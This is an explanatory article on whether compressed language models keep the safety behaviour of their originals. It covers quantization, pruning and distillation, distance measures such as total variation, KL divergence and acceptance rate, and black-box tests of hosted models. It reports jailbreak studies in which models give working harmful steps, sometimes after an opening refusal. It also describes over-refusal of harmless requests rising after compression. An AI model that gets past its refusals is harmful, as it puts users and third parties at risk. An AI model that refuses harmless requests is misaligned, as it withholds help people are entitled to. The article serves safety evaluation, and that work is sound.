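# Certifying compressed language models: chosen safety properties or full behavioural equivalence

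## What does it mean to say that a compressed model is still safe?

Model compression turns a trained language model into a smaller or cheaper one that does roughly the same work. Developers compress a model so that it fits into the memory of a phone or laptop, or so that one server can handle more users. Safety testing usually happens before compression. A developer sends the original, full-size model many harmful and harmless requests and records how it answers. Many users then run a compressed model that somebody made from the original afterwards. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) describes the chat models on laptops and phones as usually 4-bit copies of the evaluated model, often made by a third party with a single command. People tend to check that such a copy is still capable, but assume that it still refuses the same requests.

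Whether the original model's test results still apply to a compressed copy depends on what one claims about the copy. One could claim that it behaves like the original in every respect, or only that it keeps chosen behaviours, such as refusing to help with crimes. Because of how language models write, a compressed model can satisfy the narrower claim and fail the broader one on almost every answer.

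### How a language model writes an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, stresses that the model's output is this whole distribution, and that picking one token from it is a separate step. Aboulalaâ compares that step to throwing a dart at random at a line of length one, cut into pieces whose lengths equal the tokens' probabilities.

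*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy example with three candidates to follow the words "The dog chased": "cat" with probability 0.659, "ball" with 0.242 and "car" with 0.099. Sampling picks "ball" about one time in four, while greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, "cat". The temperature, T, controls how far sampling departs from greedy decoding. Sampling raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5 the probability of "cat" rises to about 0.86, and at T = 2 it falls to about 0.50. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

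The chosen token joins the text, the model computes a fresh distribution from the longer text, and the process repeats until an end marker comes up. The probability of a whole answer of n tokens is therefore a product:

P(w₁, …, wₙ | request) = P(w₁ | request) × P(w₂ | request, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | request, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, so it falls quickly as the text gets longer. If the most likely token had probability 0.45 at each of seven steps, the model would produce those seven tokens in sequence only about once in 270 samples. Two samples from the same model will therefore rarely match word for word over a paragraph.

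Suppose one user asks a chat model for help breaking into other people's email accounts, and another asks how to kill a frozen program on their own laptop. Developers want the model to refuse the first request and answer the second with a plain explanation, even though the second contains the more violent word. For the email request, the model might put 95% of its probability on first tokens that open a refusal and 2% on "Sure" (the figures are invented). Most samples will then refuse, but a few will not. The opening matters a great deal because every later distribution is conditioned on it, and Kaya cites earlier findings that refusal depends largely on the first few tokens of a reply.

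Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how consistently an unchanged model responds to the same harmful prompt. He sent 876 harmful prompts to four chat models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, each at four temperatures with five random seeds, and had another model label every reply as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the twenty runs. Some of this variation is measurement noise, since 5 to 12% of prompts changed label even with greedy decoding, which Larsen attributes to small numerical differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the labelling model. Labels also varied far more for requests for copyrighted text than for other prompts. Even so, the original model often has no single response that a compressed model could be expected to match.

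### What compression changes

All of this behaviour comes from the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Quantization stores those numbers, and sometimes the intermediate results computed from them, with fewer bits each. Original models commonly use 16 bits per weight. A weight can take 256 values at 8 bits and only 16 at 4 bits, so the software rounds each weight to one of the available values. Groups of neighbouring weights share a scaling factor that must also be stored, so a "4-bit" model uses about 4.5 bits per weight in Kaya's main format. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, takes up 14.96 GB at 16 bits, 8.50 GB at 8 bits and 5.40 GB at 4 bits.

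GGUF is a common file format for compressed models, used by llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. GGUF files come in several precisions, with labels such as Q8_0 and Q4_K_M. AWQ and GPTQ are common methods for choosing the rounded values, typically at 4 bits. Both first run sample text through the model and use the results to decide how to round. Two 4-bit copies of the same original can therefore contain different rounding errors, which strictly speaking makes them different models.

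Pruning removes weights that contribute little to the output. Von Rad and colleagues tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B with half the parameters pruned. Distillation trains a separate, smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 has students built on Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) includes four of these students. Developers also combine the methods, for example by pruning a model and then training it to imitate the original.

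*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) describes earlier lossless methods that pack 16-bit weights into about 11 bits and recover them exactly, which leaves little reason to doubt that the compressed model is as safe as the original. But these methods save much less memory than rounding, and around 4 bits per weight has become the standard target where memory is short.

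Rounding or removing a model's weights can affect safety because refusal is learned and stored in the same weights as everything else. A model trained only to continue text has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add that tendency later by training on example instructions and answers and by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of reply that people prefer. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) points out that current training procedures shape behaviour at full precision, without considering how later compression will affect it.

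A good score on ordinary tasks does not show that a compressed model is still safe. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, von Rad and colleagues found essentially no rank correlation (−0.04, where 1 would be perfect agreement) between how much task performance a compressed model kept and how much of its safety score it kept. The second therefore can't be inferred from the first, although the set of models is small and a correlation near zero does not mean that safety usually fell.

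### Two requests and six answers

Suppose the original model replies to the email request with "I can't help with that" and to the laptop request with a short explanation of how to force a program to close. A compressed model might respond differently.

| Request | Compressed model's answer | Same as the original's? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email accounts | "I can't help with that." | Yes, word for word | Yes |
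| Email accounts | "Sorry, getting into someone else's account isn't something I'll assist with." | Same decision, different words | Yes |
| Email accounts | "I can't help with that", a warning about the law, then working steps | Same opening, opposite substance | No |
| Email accounts | "Sure", then working steps | No | No |
| Frozen program | The same explanation in other words | Same substance, different words | Yes |
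| Frozen program | "I can't help with that." | No | Harms nobody, but useless |

Compressed models ordinarily still refuse, but in different words. Kaya compared 8-bit builds of three small chat models with their originals, using greedy decoding so that chance played no part. For two of the models, he also ran the original twice on 100 prompts and got identical text every time. The 8-bit builds matched their originals word for word in only 8%, 35% and 7% of replies, but the share of harmful replies changed by about one percentage point or less for each model, too little to distinguish from no change. The test was severe because Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue, which leaves many replies close to the boundary between refusing and complying. A requirement for identical text would have rejected most of the 8-bit replies, although compression had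 no visible effect on the overall rate of harm.

Some differences do affect safety. In the same experiment, between 3 and 10% of prompts received a different verdict after 8-bit quantization. Roughly as many replies became harmful as stopped being harmful, so the overall rate stayed about the same. Changes in wording may also be a sign of a more serious problem. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantized versions of six models with their baselines and found that the versions that had lost the most refusals also tended to open their remaining refusals in more varied ways (a correlation of −0.78 between growing variety and the change in refusal rate). A sudden increase in variety is therefore a reason to examine the model more closely, even though each reworded refusal is safe on its own.

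Answers that refuse and then comply cause the most trouble in practice. A program that searches for phrases like "I can't" will count them as refusals, and so will a person who reads only the first line. Kaya found many replies that opened with something like a refusal and then began to comply. Kadadekar had two different models label the same answers, and they disagreed mainly about how strictly to treat harmful content that comes with a disclaimer. Evaluators now rely heavily on models trained to label answers as safe or unsafe, called judges, though how far to trust them is a separate question. The answer to the email request seems clearly unsafe, because the user still gets working steps after the refusal.

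The last row of the table has the same response as the first row, but to a harmless request. "I can't help with that" is the right answer to one request and a failure on the other, so judging whether a response is safe requires knowing the request. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and requests with alarming wording are most likely to trigger it. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression may weaken a model's tendency to refuse or unintentionally strengthen it, so compression can also make over-refusal more likely.

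### Two claims and two standards

Behavioural equivalence is the claim that the compressed model's outputs match the original's on every topic. It can be exact, meaning that both models produce the same tokens under greedy decoding, or distributional, meaning that every possible answer is as likely as it was before compression. The reworded refusal breaks exact equivalence but not necessarily distributional equivalence, because the original may well have produced the same wording if sampled again. Deciding how close the two distributions must be requires a measure of the distance between them.

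A claim of full behavioural equivalence covers requests about frozen programs and love poems as well as break-ins, but it doesn't imply that the original's responses to any of them are acceptable. If the original gives working steps for breaking into an email account once in fifty tries, an equivalent copy will do so at the same rate.

The narrower claim concerns a safety property, which is a stated condition that each answer can be judged to meet or violate. One example is "Gives no usable help with breaking into accounts", though a serious test needs a far more careful definition. The violation rate is the probability that an answer breaks the property, over a stated set of prompts and sampling settings. The claim that a property has survived compression is only about this rate. The compressed model can still reword its answers or forget how to close a frozen program. It can also refuse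 to help with either closing a program or breaking into an account, and still score perfectly on the break-in property. An evaluator who cares about usefulness therefore has to name over-refusal as a further property and test it separately.

A compressed model that behaved exactly like the original would have every safety property to the same degree. Preserving chosen safety properties does not guarantee equivalence, since a model can keep its refusals while everything else changes. Full equivalence is also harder to achieve. Helcig and colleagues make a similar distinction for general ability, between preserving benchmark scores and preserving the output distribution. Their method preserved benchmark scores with as few as 3.3 bits per weight for some models, but needed 5 to 6 to preserve the output distribution. Their benchmarks measure capability, not refusal, so the figures illustrate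 the tradeoff only in general terms.

A second choice is whether the guarantee is relative or absolute. Under a relative guarantee, the compressed model may be worse than the original by at most a margin that the evaluator set before running the test. Under an absolute guarantee, its violation rate must be below a fixed limit, whatever the original's rate was. Behavioural equivalence is relative because it is defined only by comparison with the original. A claim about a safety property can take either form, and a compressed model can meet either guarantee while failing the other. If the original gives in to requests like the email one 1% of the time and the compressed model does so 4% of the time, the compressed model fails a relative test with a margin of two percentage points but passes an absolute test with a limit of 5%.

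The opposite case has already occurred. Kaya sent 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests written to get past a model's refusals, to Llama-3.2-3B and to a 4-bit copy of it. The original did at least part of what was asked on 45.0% of them and the copy on 34.8%. Some of the prompts were mild, so these are not rates of serious harm. If they are treated as violation rates anyway, the copy easily passes any relative test, but both models fail an absolute limit of 5% or even 30%. The ten-point fall also means the copy is not equivalent to the original. The change is not clearly an improvement, because the copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, against 9.5% for the original). That comparison was exploratory and rests on 210 prompts, but on those figures the copy would not qualify for a relative guarantee on over-refusal with a margin of two points.

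## How is behavioural equivalence defined and measured?

People who compress models use "the same as the original" in at least five senses. Roughly from strictest to loosest, they are:

1. Bit-identical computation. Every number the compressed model computes, at every layer, equals the original's number to the last bit.
2. Identical greedy text, called exact equivalence above.
3. Equal output distributions, called distributional equivalence above.
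4. Distributions within a tolerance. The probabilities may differ, but a stated measure of the distance between them stays below a stated limit.
5. Equal benchmark accuracy. Both models score the same on a set of test questions, give or take the variation between repeated runs of the original.

The second sense, identical greedy text, fits awkwardly into this order because the third sense is logically stronger. Two models with exactly equal distributions must also write the same greedy text, except where tokens tie. Identical greedy text shows only that the same token came first at each step. Users often sample instead, as *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) points out, and then the rest of the distribution matters too. Identical greedy text still belongs near the top because it breaks so easily. A tiny change in probability can swap two nearly tied tokens and change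 the rest of the answer, while a test that tolerates small distances between distributions would ignore the same change.

### Two measures of distance

The fourth sense requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. As an example, we can compare the earlier toy model, which has three candidates to follow "The dog chased", with two invented compressed copies of it.

| | Original | Copy A | Copy B |
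|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 0.659 | 0.600 | 0.7000 |
| "ball" | 0.242 | 0.280 | 0.2999 |
| "car" | 0.099 | 0.120 | 0.0001 |
| Total variation distance from the original | 0 | 0.059 | 0.099 |
| KL divergence, original to copy (nats) | 0 | 0.0075 | 0.59 |
| KL divergence, copy to original (nats) | 0 | 0.0076 | 0.11 |

All three models write "cat" under greedy decoding, so a comparison of greedy text would find no difference here.

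Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|

For copy A, the distance is ½ × (0.059 + 0.038 + 0.021) = 0.059. This is also the largest gap between the original's and the copy's probabilities for any set of outputs. The set "ball or car" has probability 0.341 under the original and 0.400 under copy A, and no set differs by more. The distance always lies between 0 and 1.

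KL divergence weights the logarithm of each probability ratio by the first distribution:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) × ln(P(v) / Q(v))

For copy A the three terms are 0.0618, −0.0353 and −0.0190, which add up to 0.0075 nats. Copy B has almost stopped writing "car". Its total variation distance is less than twice copy A's, but its KL divergence is about eighty times as large, and would be infinite if copy B gave "car" probability zero. KL divergence also depends on direction. If instead the original almost never wrote "car" and the copy did so one time in ten, the divergence from original to copy would be only 0.11 nats. KL divergence measured from the original therefore increases much more when a copy loses an output than when it gains one.

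Pinsker's inequality limits total variation distance to at most √(KL/2). For copy A, this bound is 0.061 and the true distance is 0.059. For copy B, the bound is 0.54, more than five times the true distance. Helcig and colleagues call the bound loose and prefer to measure total variation directly.

Neither measure necessarily changes with accuracy. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares the next-token distributions of original and quantized models over the whole vocabulary, immediately after each test question. For a 4-bit copy of the 7-billion-parameter model Teuken-7B, accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell only from 68.9% to 68.7%, but the total variation distance was 0.560, meaning that more than half the probability had moved to other tokens. These figures are not fully comparable, because the distance describes a single token position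 and the accuracy score depends on the probabilities of whole candidate answers. Some gap is still to be expected, because grouping outputs into classes can never increase total variation distance, as Qamar and colleagues prove. In the toy example, treating "ball" and "car" as one class, "toys", cuts copy B's distance from 0.099 to 0.041. Marking answers right or wrong also groups them, so probabilities can shift considerably within each class without changing the score.

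### Why unchanged weights can give different text

The first two senses of equivalence can fail even without compression, because computers store most numbers inexactly and the result of a long addition depends on the order of its terms. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format commonly used for language models. Between 1 and 2, BF16 can represent only multiples of 1/128, or about 0.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If the computer adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that rounds down to 1 again.

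A language model performs very many such additions for each token. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that usually run these models, split the sums into parts and add them in parallel. The split can depend on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs sharing the work, and the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. The errors are tiny and matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different word in each run, and the two answers diverged from there.

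Users of a shared server cannot control its batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He, 2025, quoted in Willison, 2025) argues that hosted models give inconsistent answers mainly because server load, and therefore batch size, varies. Its remedy is a set of routines whose results do not depend on the batch, and the model Qwen3-8B ran deterministically with them.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of this noise by running four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, more than 90% of the answers to 500 maths problems diverged somewhere between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) cites the same work for accuracy deviations of up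 to 9%. That figure is a standard deviation across the 12 configurations for the same model on a competition with 30 problems, where each answer changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. On the 500 problems, the standard deviation was about one point. For the two models that do not write long reasoning, it stayed below two points even on the competition.

Kübler and colleagues also reran an uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B on about 25,000 benchmark questions, first with the same command, then with different software, on a single GPU instead of eight, and on an older type of GPU. Between 1.3 and 2.8% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, although overall accuracy never changed by more than 0.14 points.

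A test that requires identical text would therefore sometimes fail the original model when comparing it with itself. Evaluators can reduce this noise by changing the numerical precision. Yuan and colleagues store the weights in 16 bits but compute in 32, which kept divergence below 3.4% while using about a third less memory than full 32-bit operation. Evaluators can also measure how much the original model's outputs vary across the relevant machines, and compare the compressed model's differences with that baseline.

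### Lossless for tasks or for distributions

Helcig and colleagues also start from the observation that even the original model's scores vary from run to run, because most openly available models come with recommended settings for random sampling. They ask how few bits a model needs to stay within that variation, and they set two targets. A task-lossless copy keeps at least 99% of the original's benchmark scores on average, while a distribution-lossless copy has next-token distributions practically indistinguishable from the original's.

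For the second target they introduce the expected acceptance rate (EAR). At each token position, take the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each token and add these up:

EAR = average over positions of Σ min(P(v), Q(v))

The sum equals one minus the total variation distance. For copy A it is 0.600 + 0.242 + 0.099 = 0.941. If both models drew their next token using shared random numbers, arranged to make them match as often as possible, they would choose the same token 94.1% of the time. Helcig and colleagues count only the ten tokens with the highest probability under the original model, since the others usually have very little probability. Their threshold for distribution-lossless compression is about 0.99, relaxed to 0.985 for some models.

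| Model | Bits per weight, task-lossless | Bits per weight, distribution-lossless |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.30 | 5.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.59 | 4.98 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.59 | 6.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.72 | 5.70 |

The lowest figure, 3.30, makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because it is an average over only some of the model's layers and the rest stay at 16 bits.

To find these configurations, the method gives each group of layers its own precision, from 2 to 8 bits. It first estimates how much damage each precision does in each group, by lowering the groups' precision one at a time in many random orders and averaging the change in KL divergence and EAR. A solver then searches for the smallest configuration that meets the target. For the task-lossless target, the method relies on the observation that benchmark scores fall roughly in proportion to KL divergence as long as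 the damage is small. If a 4-bit copy kept 97% of the original's score at a divergence of 0.03 nats, say, then keeping 99% would require a divergence of about 0.01.

The rounding method also matters. Symmetric quantization spaces the available values evenly around zero. If a layer's weights run from −0.8 to 1.2, the symmetric grid runs from −1.2 to 1.2 and leaves the part below −0.8 unused. The steps are then 1.2 times as wide as necessary, and the variance of the rounding error, which grows with the square of the step, is 44% higher. Asymmetric quantization shifts the grid to fit the weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reached an EAR of 0.99 with 5.5 bits per weight, while symmetric quantization needed 7. Average benchmark scores barely differed between the two methods, even though symmetric quantization changed up to three times as many top tokens as asymmetric quantization where the original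 model was most certain.

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to distributional closeness throughout this work. One strong 4-bit method kept 99.9% of Llama-3.3-70B's average score with an EAR of only 0.954, and another kept 99.5% with an EAR of 0.962. On Qwen3-8B, the task-lossless copy with 4.72 bits scored slightly above the distribution-lossless copy with 5.70, which can only be noise. The number of reasoning tokens did separate the two copies. On a set of school maths problems, the 4.72-bit copy wrote 2.2% more reasoning tokens than the original, a small but statistically clear change, while the 5.70-bit copy wrote no more than the original.

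Whole answers can still differ a good deal at an EAR of 0.99. If the two models agree with probability 0.99 at each of 200 steps, this kind of matching produces identical answers only about 13% of the time. Helcig and colleagues also fed the original Qwen3-8B's greedy answers to 15 prompts, token by token, to its 5.70-bit copy, and found that the copy preferred a different token at 1.9% of positions. They describe these differences as minor variations in style, but the copy never continued from its own choices, so the test doesn't show where those choices would have led. EAR is also an average over sample text, so a copy could change sharply at a few positions, such as the openings of refusals, and still average 0.99. Drawing conclusions about safety from this kind of closeness therefore requires a separate argument.

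### Comparing two models from their text alone

EAR and KL divergence require access to both models' probabilities. Customers of a company that hosts a model usually see only its output text, and the company may have quantized the model without telling them. Gao and colleagues designed a two-sample test for this situation in 2024. It checks whether a set of answers from the hosted model and a set from the original could have come from the same distribution.

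The evaluator first chooses prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 short Wikipedia extracts in five languages, which the model had to continue. The evaluator then samples about ten continuations per prompt from the published weights and the same number from the service, using the same sampling settings for both.

The next component is a kernel, a function that scores how similar two pieces of text are. The kernel that worked best counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same token. An alternative is to score identical answers as one and all others as zero. With enough samples this would detect any difference, but a few long answers may include no two alike, which leaves no matches to count.

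The test statistic, an estimate of a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), combines three averages:

MMD = (similarity within the first pile) + (similarity within the second pile) − 2 × (similarity between the piles)

If the piles come from the same distribution, answers are as similar across piles as within them, and the statistic is close to zero. For one-token answers, the statistic estimates the sum of the squared differences in probability. That sum is 0.0054 between the toy original and copy A, so the signal can be small.

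Some discrepancy will arise by chance, so the last step is to estimate how much. The evaluator draws both piles from the original many times and records the statistic each time. If the value for the service is higher than 95% of these, the test rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are equal. Where further samples from the original are too expensive, the evaluator can instead repeatedly shuffle the existing answers between the two piles and recompute the statistic.

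Gao and colleagues tried this on five models with known alterations, including 4-bit and 8-bit quantization and watermarking, which biases a model's word choices so that its text can later be identified. With about ten samples per prompt, the median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) was 77.4%. Power was much lower when the only change was running the model at 16 bits instead of the original 32.

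They then tested 31 commercial services run by nine companies, all offering one of four Llama models, in the summer of 2024. To be fair to the companies, they counted a service as different only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of the published model. Eleven of the 31 did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The result applies only to the services as they were that summer, and it doesn't show what the companies had changed, though quantization is one of several possibilities. A different output distribution is also not necessarily a worse one. Across pairs of sources on a programming benchmark, the size of the difference between distributions explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap.

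### What a passed test leaves open

The other 20 services passed, but that doesn't show that they were running the original model. The test assumes equality and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong. At the median power, it would miss a real alteration more than one time in five. An evaluator can also make a pass more likely by collecting fewer samples, which is the wrong incentive for certification. Kübler and colleagues likewise note that a compressed model that passes their test for lost accuracy may still be slightly worse. To support a claim of equivalence, the test has to start from the opposite assumption, that the models differ by more than a margin, and the evaluator has to collect enough evidence to reject it.

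More samples would not always help, because the position-counting kernel depends only on how often each token occurs at each position. Suppose the original model answers a question about two chemicals with "Yes, dangerous" half the time and "No, harmless" the other half, while the copy answers "Yes, harmless" half the time and "No, dangerous" the other half. At each position, every token is as common in the copy's answers as in the original's, so the true discrepancy is zero, even though the two models never give the same answer.

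The choice of kernel therefore determines which differences the test detects. Gao and colleagues mention replacing the string comparison with an automatic check of whether each answer is correct, which would make the procedure a test for differences in accuracy. A safe or unsafe label can be used in the same way. Two answers then count as similar if both are unsafe, whatever their wording, and for each prompt the statistic estimates the squared difference between the two models' violation rates. Rewording a refusal no longer affects the result. Gao and colleagues consider it a weakness that the discrepancy can be zero for models that differ, but an evaluator wants the test to ignore other differences when the claim concerns only a safety property.

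If the violation rate on a prompt rises from 1% to 4% or falls from 4% to 1%, the squared difference is 0.0009. Changes in opposite directions on different prompts therefore can't cancel out, as they can when overall rates are compared. But squaring also removes the sign of the change, so a copy that had become much safer would fail the test as readily as one that had become dangerous. A guarantee that the copy is no worse than the original has to use the signed difference between the violation rates.

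## What does closeness to the original guarantee about safety?

An evaluator must define a violation before comparing two models' violation rates. Showing that the models' output distributions are close enough removes this need, because their violation rates must then be similar under any definition.

### A limit on every violation rate at once

For a fixed prompt and fixed sampling settings, let P(A) be the probability that the original model's answer falls in a set A of possible answers, and let Q(A) be the same probability for the compressed model. If A is the set of all answers that violate a safety property, P(A) and Q(A) are the two models' violation rates on that prompt.

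The set with the largest gap Q(A) − P(A) contains every answer that has become more likely after compression and no answer that has become less likely. Both distributions add up to one, so the total gain equals the total loss, and each is half the sum of the absolute differences. That is the total variation distance, TV. Any other set misses some of the gains or includes some of the losses, so for every set A:

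Q(A) ≤ P(A) + TV

Total variation distance (TV) here compares distributions over whole answers, not single tokens. The same reasoning limits how far a rate can fall, and it applies to over-refusal as well as harm. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian et al., 2026) extends the point to any test that might tell two models apart, including a score on a fixed evaluation metric. The average score can change by at most TV on a scale from 0 to 1, and by at most nine times TV on a scale from 1 to 10.

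The derivation holds for any set of answers A, which is the main argument for certifying equivalence. A list of safety properties covers only the harms on the list. Suppose somebody discovers after release that the original sometimes gives dangerous advice about combining two medicines, a harm nobody tested the compressed model for. If an evaluator had shown that the distance on such prompts was at most 0.01, the compressed model could give that advice at most one percentage point more often than the original. The same limit applies to how often any judge, even a poor one, labels the answers unsafe, because the answers it labels unsafe are also a set.

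The limit depends on the sampling settings. Suppose that at temperature 1 the original opens its answer with "I" 51% of the time and "Sure" 49% of the time, while the compressed model does the reverse. The distance for that first token is 0.02, but it grows to 0.04 at temperature 0.5 and about 0.20 at 0.1. Under greedy decoding the models always choose different tokens, so the distance is 1. A certificate issued for one temperature therefore doesn't guarantee the same limit at a lower one.

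A separate guarantee applies to each token under greedy decoding. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) proves that if the most likely token changes, the distance at that position must be at least half the gap between the original's top two probabilities. If the original opens a refusal with "I" at 90% and its next choice has 4%, the gap is 0.86, so no other token can displace "I" unless the distance there reaches 0.43. The protection shrinks with the gap, so it is large for confident refusals and almost zero for close calls.

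### The price of not defining harm

A measure that doesn't depend on the content of the answers also counts harmless changes. Here are two hypothetical copies of a model with only three possible answers to the request about email accounts.

| | Original | Copy C | Copy D |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | 60.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| "Sorry, I won't assist with that." | 39.9% | 69.9% | 38.9% |
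| Working steps | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Total variation distance from the original | 0 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| KL divergence, original to copy (nats) | 0 | 0.19 | 0.008 |
| Largest ratio of copy's to original's probability | 1 | 1.75 | 11 |

Copy C has only changed its preferred way of refusing. Copy D gives working steps eleven times as often as the original. An equivalence test with a limit of 0.05 on total variation distance would reject copy C and accept copy D, and so would a similar limit on the KL divergence. A limit low enough to reject copy D would also reject almost every copy that words its refusals differently. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) makes the same point about a related measure, which shows how large a behavioural change is but not whether it is desirable.

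The original model can fail a very strict limit on distance, just as it can fail a test for identical text. Price and colleagues compared two routines for the same part of the model's calculation, using identical weights. As they averaged out the random noise, the estimated distance between the two settled at a positive value instead of falling to zero.

At larger distances, closeness is a poor measure of what has changed. Felicio studied 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models and found that the share of positions where the most likely token changed was usually close to the average total variation distance, with a median ratio of 1.05. The distance is thus a good guide to how many choices have changed, but it does not reliably predict how those changes affect accuracy. On school maths problems, two pruning methods each produced a divergence of 0.10 nats per token in Gemma-3-4B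 and changed nearly the same share of tokens, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points and the other raised it by 4.8.

*SemanticFold* (Liu and Huang, 2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of compression, which merges neighbouring internal states while the model runs. Protecting the end of the prompt from merging reduced the average KL divergence at the answer position from 1.404 to 0.527 nats. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but the confidence interval was −3.1 to 6.2, so it may not have improved at all. The paper concludes that closeness between distributions does not certify behaviour. That is right at these distances and consistent with the guarantee above, because Pinsker's inequality allows a total variation distance of up to 0.51 at 0.527 nats, so an event's probability could change by as much as 51 percentage points. The guarantee is useful only when the distance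 is small compared with the violation rate that matters.

### A rare harm

This condition is hard to meet because serious harms are often rare. Suppose the original gives working steps in 0.1% of its answers to some harmful request, and the whole-answer distance is 0.01. The compressed model's rate can then be as high as 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011, or 1.1%, eleven times the original's. Copy D shows that this can happen.

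A user who draws 100 independent samples has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of getting working steps at least once from the original, and about a 67% chance (1 − 0.989¹⁰⁰) from the compressed model. To guarantee that the per-sample rate no more than doubles, the evaluator would need a distance of at most 0.001.

Evaluators more often report KL divergence. If the divergence from the original to the compressed model is 0.01 nats over the whole answer, Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to √(0.01/2) ≈ 0.0707. With an original violation rate of 0.001, the compressed model's rate could be as high as 0.001 + 0.0707 = 0.0717, or about 7.2%.

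That figure is far too pessimistic, because Pinsker's inequality has to hold for every event and is close to exact only for events with a probability near 50%. Grouping outputs into classes can never increase KL divergence either, a rule called the data-processing inequality, and this gives a better limit. Here there are two classes, answers that break the property and answers that don't. If p is the original's violation rate and q the compressed model's, then:

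p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ KL

With p = 0.001, the left side reaches 0.01 at the highest permitted q. At q = 0.0135 the two terms are −0.0026 and 0.0126, which add up to just under 0.01, and at q = 0.0136 the sum is just over. The violation rate can therefore be at most about 1.35%. The KL divergence alone cannot give a tighter bound, because a compressed model could reach this limit exactly by scaling the probabilities of all violations up by one factor and those of all other answers down by another.

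If 0.01 nats is instead the divergence from the compressed model to the original, swapping p and q in the formula limits the compressed model's violation rate to about 0.82%. If the original never broke the property, any violation by the compressed model would make this divergence infinite. In that case, a divergence of 0.01 nats from the original to the compressed model would still allow a violation rate of almost 1%.

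Neither measure limits the relative rise very well, but a bound on the ratio of probabilities limits it directly. If no answer is more than 1.5 times as likely under the compressed model as under the original, adding up the probabilities of the answers in A gives Q(A) ≤ 1.5 × P(A). A violation rate of 0.1% can then rise to at most 0.15%. The table compares these limits for three original violation rates.

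| Bound over whole answers | Original rate: one in a million | Original rate: 0.1% | Original rate: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 51% |
| KL, original to compressed, 0.01 nats (Pinsker) | 7.1% | 7.2% | 57% |
| The same, by the data-processing inequality | 1.0% | 1.35% | 57% |
| KL, compressed to original, 0.01 nats (data-processing inequality) | 0.16% | 0.82% | 57% |
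| Probability ratio at most 1.5 | 0.00015% | 0.15% | 75% |

The ratio bound is by far the strongest for rare harms and the weakest for common ones. It is also the hardest to establish, since a single answer can break it and nobody can check every possible answer. Small changes in software settings can also break it. Services often let the model sample only from its most likely tokens, and Price and colleagues point out that restricting one model to its top 20 tokens and the other to its top 30 makes a KL divergence infinite. The ratio also becomes infinite if the compressed model can produce a token that the original's settings exclude.

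A looser version allows some answers to be more than 1.5 times as likely under the compressed model as under the original. If δ is the total probability above that limit, summed over those answers, then Q(A) ≤ 1.5 × P(A) + δ for every A. With δ = 0.0005, a violation rate of 0.1% could rise to at most 0.20%. Replacing 1.5 with 1 turns δ into the total variation distance, so the first bound in this section is a special case.

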